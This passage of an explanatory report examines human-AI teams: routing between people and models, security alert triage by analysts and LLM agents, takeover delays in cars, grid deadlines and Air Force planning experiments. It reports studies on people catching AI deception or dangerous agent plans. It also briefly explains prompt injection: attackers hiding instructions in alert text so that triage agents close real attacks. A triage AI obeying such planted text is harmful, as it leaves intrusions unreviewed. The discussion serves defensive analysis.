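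Real people do worse than this because they tend to make the same mistakes, so the second person can confirm the first one's wrong override. An earlier study of six datasets, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), found that the tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it scored below the AI alone on all six datasets, even for predictions of criminal rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person.

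The tree also performs badly when people are poor at the task. In one of the ten datasets, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 87% of the time, while people did so 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The formula for independent errors puts the tree's accuracy at about 70%. Participants who simply saw the AI's answer and its accuracy record beat the tree by six points, because anything that made them defer to the AI more improved their score.

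The tree needs one human judgement for every case and a second in 20% to 49% of cases. This makes it an attractive way to save labour for an organisation that already uses two people for each decision, as many breast-screening programmes do. A security centre with more alerts than its analysts can read could not use it for every alert.

### Tests with newer models

The AI systems in those ten datasets were modest, with accuracies between 52% and 87%. More accurate systems leave less for people to correct. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, only slightly above the 74% of those without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

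Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points by routing questions between people and GPT-5-mini, but this may not be a real improvement, because their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. Their questions came from nine sources, and they also tried two ways of helping people with the questions where the model's confidence was lowest.

In the first, participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. They improved mostly by copying the model's correct answers rather than by catching its mistakes. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance.

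In the second, the model split each question into smaller ones and handed off the parts it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points for reading long documents but was zero for detecting deception. When given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

The deception tasks are the closest of the nine to security work. In one of them, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the model noticed technical threats. A good system for routing cases between them could have used that difference, but on these tasks the model's stated confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

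Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, followed this up with 3,957 questions, 416 participants and two newer models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous and whether a model was lying. Groups of three unaided participants, voting on each answer, were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3%. The participants were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a router that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%.

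Real routers fell far short of that. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which biases the comparison in the routers' favor, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

People were worse at catching the models' errors when they had AI assistance. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw three candidate answers from the model. Splitting the task into parts with Gemini had a similar effect. Assisted groups did better on the questions that the models got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The detection rate for unsafe detailed plans fell from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.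 Participants were not randomly assigned to the conditions, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

The participants' errors were less correlated with each model's errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). This is a reason to keep people involved, because a person can offer a better second opinion than another model, provided that somebody can tell when to listen to them.

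However, the 12.7% comes only from tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. Shi and colleagues chose these tasks deliberately, because a team can add little where the AI is nearly perfect. The most common reason they discarded a candidate task was that it was too easy for AI. On one discarded task, finding hidden flaws planted in computer code, the model was right 95.8% of the time, so perfect human correction could have added only 4.2 percentage points.

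### A team that beat its AI

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, report a clearer success in a task more like operations. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of one product over a series of periods. Demand could shift without warning, deliveries took time and some orders never arrived. A standard formula recommended how much to order. The AI was a language model that read this recommendation and could depart from it. The scores measure profit on a common scale:

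| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| The AI alone | 0.482 |
| The AI, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who sees the AI's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

The team in the bottom row beat both the AI alone and people who had only the formula. Baek and colleagues also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of individuals, depending on the demand history, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone, so the result does not come just from weak players copying the AI while strong ones ignored it.

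People helped by noticing things the model had missed, such as an order that was never going to arrive. The AI had performed slightly better than people using the formula, so this result is also an exception to the rule that teams do worse than AI alone when the AI is stronger than the people.

The fourth row, in which participants let the AI run and offered guidance at intervals, may be more relevant to control rooms because supervisory control often works this way. These participants did no better than the AI alone. In this game, human judgement added value only when the person made every decision, which also takes the most time.

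The experiment used three demand histories and one product. The models in the wider study were fast, inexpensive versions. A stronger model might detect a missing delivery without help, so one improvement to the software could eliminate the team's advantage over AI alone.

### What the laboratory leaves out

In the inventory game, unlike nearly all of the other experiments, one decision affects the next. Participants in the others receive a complete case with a question, answer it and move on, whereas an operator watching a live system must first notice that there is a problem. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) notes that research usually treats routing as a single choice made before the answer, while in continuing work the value of involving a partner changes as the situation develops. For example, a dispatcher brought in at the first voltage swing can do more than one brought in an hour later.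 Because most experiments present each problem ready-made, they probably overstate how well people would do with a stream of data.

They can also understate it, because participants and AI usually see the same material, as in hotel-review experiments. This removes the private information, such as a phone call from Portugal, that the previous section identified as the operator's most durable advantage.

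Few experiments set a time limit. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes one that gave participants five minutes to classify 30 distorted images, an average of ten seconds each. For each image, they could accept the AI's answer or work it out themselves. This creates real time pressure, but the deadline applies to the whole batch, and the images do not get worse over time. In an emergency, each problem has its own deadline, and a correct answer that arrives late is useless. Accuracy scores do not reflect this unless the experimenter counts late answers as wrong, a rule that would usually favor AI alone because it answers faster.

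Rare events are harder to study. Half of the videos in the deepfake dataset were fake, half of the headlines were false, and half of the lesions in one of the skin-cancer tests were melanomas. If one security alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a session of 30 randomly chosen alerts has only about a 3% chance of containing one. Participants may also see few AI errors. Someone who judges 30 cases with an AI that is right 99% of the time has about a one in four chance of seeing it make a mistake. Experimenters can use a weaker AI or add more errors, but then participants expect errors and look for them, unlike an operator who has seen nothing go wrong for a month.

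Most participants were also amateurs. In the ten datasets behind the confirmation tree, about 150 of the 1,229 people were medical specialists, and the others were mainly members of the public recruited online. Professionals would know more, but they would not necessarily work better with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy between types of participant, and the participants in Goh's study were physicians. The experiments lack people with months of experience of one AI, who have had time to learn where it fails.

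Finally, the experiments score each case separately. A wrong answer about a bird loses one point and doesn't affect the next photograph. In the inventory game, a bad order affects later periods, but only for the same product. When a grid operator wrongly rejects a switching action, that error affects the voltage for everyone connected to that part of the network, as well as the decisions that the operator, the AI and the neighbouring control rooms face next. Counting it as one error in 30 would leave out most of the harm.

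## What does a person add when there are too many alerts to read?

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers and networks for break-ins. Detection software raises an alert when an event matches a suspicious pattern. In a step called triage, a first-line analyst gathers evidence and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. A wrong escalation mostly wastes time, but a wrongly closed alert may get no further attention, which can leave an intruder undisturbed.

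### Why accurate detectors raise mostly false alarms

Suppose one event in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and a detector flags 99% of attack events and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 events, it would flag 99 of the 100 attack events and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

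People who expect a 99% accurate detector to be right 99% of the time when it raises an alert commit the base-rate fallacy, because they overlook how rare attacks are. Real centres can face much worse odds than this example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, cites measurements from one large site where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

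### Why the backlog grows so suddenly

If a centre receives 4,500 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes, it has 750 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than 31 analysts on duty around the clock. If AI closes 95% of the alerts, 225 remain, which take 37.5 hours. Two analysts on duty around the clock supply 48 hours, so they would be busy 78% of the time.

The remaining 22% is not waste. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from an alert's arrival to a decision is

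service time / (1 − utilisation)

where the service time is the average time spent on one alert and utilisation is the share of the analyst's time that the work takes up. The model assumes one analyst, alerts that arrive at random and handling times that vary widely. With a service time of ten minutes, it gives:

| Utilisation | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 50 minutes |
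| 90% | 100 minutes |
| 95% | 200 minutes |
| 99% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Delays rise sharply near full load because alerts come in bursts, and an analyst can clear the backlog from a burst only in time that would otherwise be idle. With little idle time, the next burst arrives before that backlog is cleared. Above 100% load, the queue keeps growing until the overload ends.

A small change in the AI's performance can therefore matter a lot. If each of the two analysts has a separate queue and the AI closes 95% of alerts, the analysts get 225 alerts and the mean time is about 46 minutes. If the AI closes 94%, they get 270 alerts, their utilisation rises to 94%, and the mean time rises to 160 minutes. Sharing one queue would shorten both times, but the second would still be about three times the first unless the system adjusted what it passed on according to the analysts' workload.

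These delays use up the time available to respond. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move on from the first machine they had entered. An analyst who reaches the alert after 160 minutes will probably be dealing with a break-in that has spread to other machines.

### How many attacks the AI closes unseen

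In the first example, 9% of alerts were real. At that rate, 4,500 alerts would include about 406 real ones. An AI that closes 95% of the alerts passes on only 225, so it must close at least 181 real ones, however good it is. Closing 95% of alerts makes sense only where well under 5% of them are real attacks.

If one alert in 10,000 were real, the centre would receive about 164 real alerts a year. An AI that wrongly closed 3% of these would miss about five, and one that wrongly closed 40% would miss about 66. Ndichu and colleagues put the usual limit for production systems at 2%, or about three a year. One attack can set off several alerts, so missing an alert does not always mean missing the attack.

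The centre would have trouble finding out which kind of AI it had. Rechecking 100 randomly chosen closed alerts would take nearly 17 hours of analysts' time every day, and if the AI wrongly closed five alerts a year, analysts would find one about once every eight years. Planting simulated attacks and counting how many the AI closes would give an answer much sooner.

### Alert fatigue and sensible neglect

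Alert fatigue is a decline in attention after long exposure to alerts that need no action. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring three things: the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. They describe how analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming for high-severity alerts, or relying on the tool's severity score. Each habit creates a blind spot that a skilled attacker can exploit.

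Yet ignoring an alert can be the right decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard rule from decision theory. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability that the alert is real is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

In their example, a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Alerts from the detector described above are real 9.0% of the time, just below that threshold, so an analyst who weighs the errors this way would be right to ignore them all.

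A missed attack usually costs far more than checking an alert. Say a ten-minute check costs $10. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. If one alert in 10,000 is real and every missed attack leads to such a breach, ignoring an alert costs $488 on average, so checking it is worthwhile. But most missed attacks don't lead to a $4.88 million loss. If fewer than about one in 50 did, skipping the check would be cheaper.

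When an analyst in an overloaded centre spends ten minutes checking one alert, another alert goes unread. Analysts have to skip some alerts, and it makes sense to skip those least likely to be real. Fatigue does damage when analysts also start to ignore alerts that are worth reading. Skipping the least likely alerts has a weakness too, because it treats the probability of an attack as fixed. An attacker who learns which alerts a centre ignores can choose methods that trigger only those.

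### What analysts ask a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Participation was voluntary, and a few people accounted for much of the use. According to the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the queries concerned understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22% writing or editing text. Conversations were short, and 41% were one-offs. Analysts mostly wanted help making sense of evidence and made the final judgement themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, similarly reports in its *AI cybersecurity study* that they preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

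This does not prove that analysts should keep making the final decision. The model could not settle a case because it had only what an analyst typed in, with no access to the internet or to eSentire's security systems. The study also did not measure whether the answers improved analysts' work, since it only describes what they asked.

Other researchers have measured whether AI assistance makes people more accurate, with mixed results. In Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' *ContextBuddy* (2025), 13 people without security expertise classified network events with and without an assistant that suggested which background information to look at. The assistant raised their accuracy by 21.1% and cut their time by 24%. A Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot with 149 novices found a 7% gain in accuracy, though Ndichu and colleagues discount it because the company was testing its own product.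 *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier case in which analysts at a working security operations centre made little use of a tool that explained its AI's output, and their accuracy did not improve.

### A companion in a university centre

In a newer study, the AI had access to the evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months of fieldwork at the security centre of a large university. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as first-line analysts and built an AI companion for the job they were learning. Other experienced analysts, most of them also students, could use it during the last four months.

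An analyst starts the companion by entering the number of the ticket that records an alert. The companion checks the suspicious outside address against reputation services, searches the logs for the internal computer that contacted the address, and traces that computer to its owner. Each search depends on the result of the one before. It then drafts a report in the centre's usual format, with a verdict, a recommended action and supporting evidence. Analysts can ask for more, or rewrite the standing instructions that set the order of the steps and the report's layout. The companion runs on the university's own hardware, mostly with a small language model called GLM-4.7-Flash. It can read data but cannot close a ticket or change anything on the network.

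The researchers compared the companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets:

| What the analyst kept | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft text | 98 | 91% |
| The recommended action | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |

The 91% figure, which the paper puts first, therefore overstates how much the analysts agreed with the companion. They often kept its evidence but changed its conclusion.

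Many of these changes relied on local knowledge. The companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. This might be alarming in a company, but university students do it routinely. The analysts knew this, but the companion lacked that information, which makes it a case of the information asymmetry that Hemmer and colleagues describe. Adding a sentence about student computers to the companion's instructions could close this gap, and analysts would then contribute less to alerts of that kind.

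On seven tickets, the companion labelled the alert malicious but the analyst judged it harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the companion, which had treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's background notes as if it were on the computer under investigation. They regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw no reason to do more. The companion also once invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst caught by asking where it had come from.

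Nearly all of the analysts' changes led to less action. They removed the recommended action from 34 tickets, never added one, and raised the verdict on only two. Either good information or fatigue could explain this pattern.

### What it takes to save time

At first, hardly anyone used the companion. Analysts ran only three tickets through it in the first four weeks, when it reported its search results as text. A language model can make up text, so they could not rely on a result without looking it up again. The researchers then had the software capture screenshots of the pages it consulted, and the companion's share of tickets rose to 48% over the last four weeks. They conclude that easy checking matters more for adoption than accuracy alone. With only three tickets from before the change, the evidence for this is thin, but the reasoning is sound. Ndichu and colleagues express it as a ratio:

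manual time / (AI's running time + checking + switching between tools + remaining work)

The AI saves time only if producing and verifying its draft takes less time than doing the job without it. For example, a ten-minute job takes eleven minutes if the draft takes two minutes to produce and nine to verify.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time. One analyst estimated that a ticket took 10 to 20 minutes manually, and had a median of 9.9 minutes with the companion. Another estimated about 15 minutes and had a median of 7.6. The third estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, and had a median of 20.6, so that analyst's saving rests mainly on their own impression. The measured times include interruptions, which would make the companion look slower than it was, and the manual times are recollections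 that could be too high or too low.

Other limits are harder to allow for. The study covers one centre, and three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets. They chose which tickets to give the companion and may have picked ones that suited it. The researchers also built the tool they were evaluating. The most important limit for the comparison with AI alone is that nobody checked whether the companion's own verdicts were correct, so the study cannot show whether the analysts improved those verdicts or made them worse.

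Under the queue formula, an analyst who is busy 90% of the time with ten-minute alerts decides each one an average of 100 minutes after it arrives. If the companion cuts the work on each alert to seven minutes, the analyst is busy 63% of the time and the average falls to 19 minutes. A centre that can almost keep up would therefore benefit greatly. But in the imaginary centre with 750 hours of work a day, a saving of 30% to 50% leaves at least 375 hours, enough to occupy 16 analysts around the clock. At that volume, the AI has to close most alerts without anyone reading them.

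### Agents that triage alone

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tests how well AI investigates security alerts. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity that includes a multi-stage attack. The AI receives one alert at a time, searches the records for evidence and decides whether to close or escalate the alert. The main test had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack.

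They tried five common ways of organising an AI agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The best was the simplest, which made a few searches and gave an answer. The worst, which wrote questions to check its own answer and then revised it, missed 70.2%. Records of the agents' searches revealed three typical failures:

- Agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety. When none of its searches returned anything, one design closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.
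- Reviewing their own answers made agents worse. The design that missed the most attacks corrected 25 wrong decisions during its review and spoiled 132 right ones.
- Agents did not investigate more before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody would look at a closed alert again. Four of the five designs had found less evidence when they closed one.

The researchers then built AIDA, a system designed to avoid these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second agent sees the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third decides, and may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search has been thorough. Using the same model, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

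The debate between agents may matter less than the rules for gathering evidence. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, AIDA's first agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms.

These results also depend on an unusual set of alerts. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. AIDA missed four of the five alerts that came from other stages of the attack. A second test with a different and more varied attack is more reassuring, because AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337 alerts.

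Attacks also made up 18% of the alerts, far more than in a working centre. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. In a centre with 4,500 alerts a day, of which one in 10,000 is real, the same rate would produce about 53 escalations a day. Checking them would take under nine hours instead of 750. But fewer than one in 100 of them would be real, so analysts would still face the conditions that produce alert fatigue.

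GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and today's much stronger models would probably have lower miss rates. The choice of model matters a great deal. With the AIDA design, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B performed as well as GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B, also small, caught fewer than one attack alert in ten.

No analysts took part in ALERT-BENCH, and the university study did not score the AI alone, so neither shows whether people improve on AI in this work.

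### Should AI take over first-line triage?

The case for automation is strongest when alerts would otherwise go unread. Two analysts on duty around the clock can properly check 288 of the 4,500 daily alerts, or 6.4%. If they picked alerts at random, they would miss about 94% of the real ones, whereas the worst agent in ALERT-BENCH missed 70%. Sorting by severity would improve the analysts' odds, but most alerts would still go unread. Requiring a person to decide every case in such a centre would therefore not ensure that each one received careful human judgement.

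Faster attacks strengthen the argument. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents help attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, and AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026. More attacks mean more alerts, and a modest increase is enough to overwhelm a team that is already near full load. If analysts are busy 90% of the time, 10% more alerts will keep them busy 99% of the time and raise the mean time to a decision from 100 minutes to nearly 17 hours. Hiring would relieve the load only slowly. Casoria and colleagues cite a worldwide shortage of 4.8 million security workers and report that 70% of analysts with under five years' experience leave within three years.

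Their own economic simulation of language models in security centres also favours autonomy. Most of the arrangements they modelled lost money, partly because analysts spent time checking the AI's output and redoing what it got wrong. With the most accurate models, a centre could expect to recover an up-front investment of about 10% of its operating costs, and full autonomy raised that to between 80% and 90%. This result assumes that the quality of the final work stays at the human level, which remains uncertain when nobody checks it.

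Practitioners are more cautious. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security centres at 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive jobs such as writing reports but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms had long been the main complaint in security centres, but as these practitioners imagined handing more work to AI, they worried more about missing attacks because people relied on it too much, a form of automation bias. They still wanted to adopt the technology and felt that competition left them little choice. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of the technical objections may be out of date.

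Attackers who adapt are a more lasting reason for caution. They control some of the text that a triage agent reads, such as web addresses and file names, and can hide instructions in it, a technique called prompt injection. Thurner and colleagues left this off their list of risks, but participants kept bringing it up. An attacker who finds a method that triggers only alerts the AI reliably closes can also use it repeatedly, possibly against every centre that runs the same product. Human analysts make plenty of mistakes too, but their mistakes vary more between people and shifts, so an attacker cannot rely on them in the same way. More AI-assisted attacks therefore increase both the need for the AI's speed and the harm from its predictable mistakes.

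The evidence from real centres is also weak. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors increasingly advertise autonomous AI for security centres, although little is known about how practitioners use it. Of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, only nine used evidence from real operations, and only one tested its system in more than one environment. The survey concludes that the evidence does not yet support full autonomy for critical security decisions.

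That conclusion is consistent with letting AI close familiar kinds of alert without review, provided the centre has tested it on planted attacks of those kinds. When analysts cannot read most of the queue, this is probably safer than leaving the alerts unread. Analysts are more useful for resolving cases that the AI cannot, and for supplying facts that it cannot look up.

Analysts can also apply one judgement to many alerts. DeepCASE, a system described in the survey, groups similar sequences of events for an analyst to label as a group. In a test that included data from a real company, this cut the analysts' workload by about 90%. The university's analysts could have done something similar by deciding once that tunnels from student computers are harmless, instead of closing 15 tickets one at a time. But an intruder on a student's computer could then use such a tunnel without anyone reviewing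 it, so someone would have to keep checking whether the rule was still safe.

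## What can a person decide when only seconds or minutes are left?

Grid operators and pilots often cannot leave an alert until later, as a security analyst sometimes can. What they can contribute depends on how much of the available time is left when they are ready to decide.

### Where the time goes

The available time has to cover five stages: detecting the problem, notifying the operator, understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting. Better software can shorten the first four, but the time needed to act is often fixed. For example, operators can't speed up a power plant's warm-up.

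Grid operators therefore work backwards from the deadline. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe the "last time to decide", the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time

The lead time is how long the action takes to have its effect. Suppose a power line becomes overloaded at 14:00. As it heats up, it expands and sags, and at 14:20 it will disconnect automatically. The operator has three possible remedies:

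| Remedy | Lead time | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the output of a gas plant | 12 minutes | 14:08 |
| Reroute power at a substation | 3 minutes | 14:17 |
| Discharge a battery near the line | 1 minute | 14:19 |

The software detects the overload at 14:01, but the operator is busy with something else and does not open the alarm until 14:03. The operator then takes four minutes to understand the problem and another five to compare the remedies in a simulator. At 14:12, there is still time to reroute power or use the battery, but it is four minutes too late for the gas plant.

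If an AI had already run the simulations, the operator might need only one minute to compare the results. The operator would then be ready at 14:08, just in time to choose any of the three, and would still be the one making the decision.

Earlier detection helps even more. A forecast at 13:30 would leave 38 minutes to decide about the gas plant. Mussi and colleagues distinguish preventive actions, which operators plan before a foreseeable problem, from remedial ones, which they take in real time. Waiting can also be useful, because the overload may never happen and preventive action costs money. The last time to decide shows how long an operator can wait before losing an option. When lead times vary, a long estimate is safer. If the gas plant sometimes needs 15 minutes, for example, the operator should decide by 14:05.

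### Getting back into the situation

Someone who has not been following events may need more than four minutes to understand the problem, because they first have to rebuild their situation awareness. Researchers have measured this kind of delay extensively in cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then alert the driver to take over.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites covers 520 cases from the literature, in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but some take much longer, so a system designed around the average would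 give slower drivers too little time.

Drivers who get very little time to take over react fast but tend to overreact, while those who are asked very early may dismiss the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need in the current situation and adding a buffer. In a control room, this would mean giving more warning to an operator who has been working on something else than to one who has been watching the problem develop.

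Some systems give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars that issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. That is about a fifth of the average takeover time, so a driver who relied on the request could not have acted as the safety backup, although that was formally the driver's role.

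When drivers first move the wheel or pedal, they have only begun to recover. In the emergency takeovers studied in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, drivers' perception, decisions and control returned to normal gradually, at speeds that varied from person to person.

Even drivers who are supposed to be watching the road need time to bring a situation under control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyzes real-road recordings of driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under the driver's constant supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds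 before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point, on average, about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

The result shows why a handover should not use up all the available time. It does not show that the drivers made things worse, because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, and nobody knows what the assistance system would have done if it had stayed on.

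A driver has to take in a short stretch of road and a few other vehicles. A grid operator may have to take in hundreds of power lines, and an air traffic supervisor dozens of flights, so both would probably need minutes rather than the seconds a driver needs.

### Which role fits the time available

A person's useful role depends on how much time is left compared with how much they need, so five minutes may be enough for one operator but not for another.

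| Time left for the operator | Useful role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to understand the problem | Set limits in advance and let the machine act | A railway supervisor sets the delay at which software reschedules trains |
| Enough to spot a reason to stop | Veto | An analyst stops software from isolating a laptop that a surgeon is using |
| Enough to check a finished proposal | Approve | An air traffic supervisor accepts a new division of the airspace |
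| Enough to develop and test ideas | Explore options with the AI | The supervisor and the AI compare several divisions an hour ahead |

A veto can take less time than an approval because a single fact may be enough to justify it. The analyst who knows about the surgeon can veto without working out whether the laptop is infected. But the analyst must already know the fact, because a short veto window leaves no time to look for it.

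In air traffic control, a supervisor's role can change with the time available. Supervisors split and merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers look after. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors make some of these decisions one to two hours ahead, for example when the military plans to use part of the airspace, and others within minutes, for example when a controller falls ill. An AI could explore options with the supervisor when there is an hour or more to decide. When there are only minutes, it might offer one plan for approval, an arrangement called "management by consent", or carry out the plan and let the supervisor revise it afterwards.

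Setting limits in advance is a form of control that is easy to overlook because the person does nothing during the emergency. The railway supervisor can take a week to choose the delay threshold, test it on past disruptions and ask colleagues about it. But the supervisor has to imagine the emergency beforehand, and a limit chosen for ordinary delays may be wrong for a flood.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

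Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested how much AI can speed up military planning. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. The third experiment, in September 2025, focused on courses of action, plans that set out a sequence of moves and the support they need.

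According to the Air Force's account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the machines produced plans in under a minute, and evaluators judged 97% of the best system's plans viable. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were judged viable. The Air Force was reporting on its own experiment, and its figures compare machines with people rather than with human-machine teams. They don't show how good the plans were after a person had worked on them with the software, or whether that person improved them.

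The comparison also favours the machines. It sets the best of seven software teams against typical human performance, and the account gives no viability figures for the other six. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the 97% score had reformatted all the data for its software. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that can be carried out.

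Still, people in a real emergency also have to absorb unfamiliar documents under time pressure. The gap between 48% and 97% is also large, and these caveats probably don't explain all of it.

The other experiments reveal little more about combined teams. MASH, held in May 2026, joined tools for three planning steps together.

| Experiment | People alone | Software | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
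| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, some not viable | No figures |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best system | No figures |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one captain's account | No figures | Five or six tasks in that time, by the same account |
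| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | No figures | No figures |

The seven-fold gain in DASH 1 is the closest to a measured team result. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that battle managers worked through a combat scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. This is evidence of augmentation in speed, although some of the gain may have come from practice. The account doesn't compare the team with the software working alone, so it doesn't show synergy.

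Later experiments also included runs with and without AI. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* mentions that DASH 2 compared people alone with human-machine teams, but gives no results for the teams. The captain whose estimate for MASH appears in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026) also had a week's practice between his slow task and his fast ones. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured runs with and without the tools in the July 2026 experiment, but doesn't give the measurements.

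Estimates of the machines' speed advantage in DASH 2 depend on the method of calculation. Ohlund put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated about 400-fold by dividing the time by the number of plans.

### Choosing from a long list of plans

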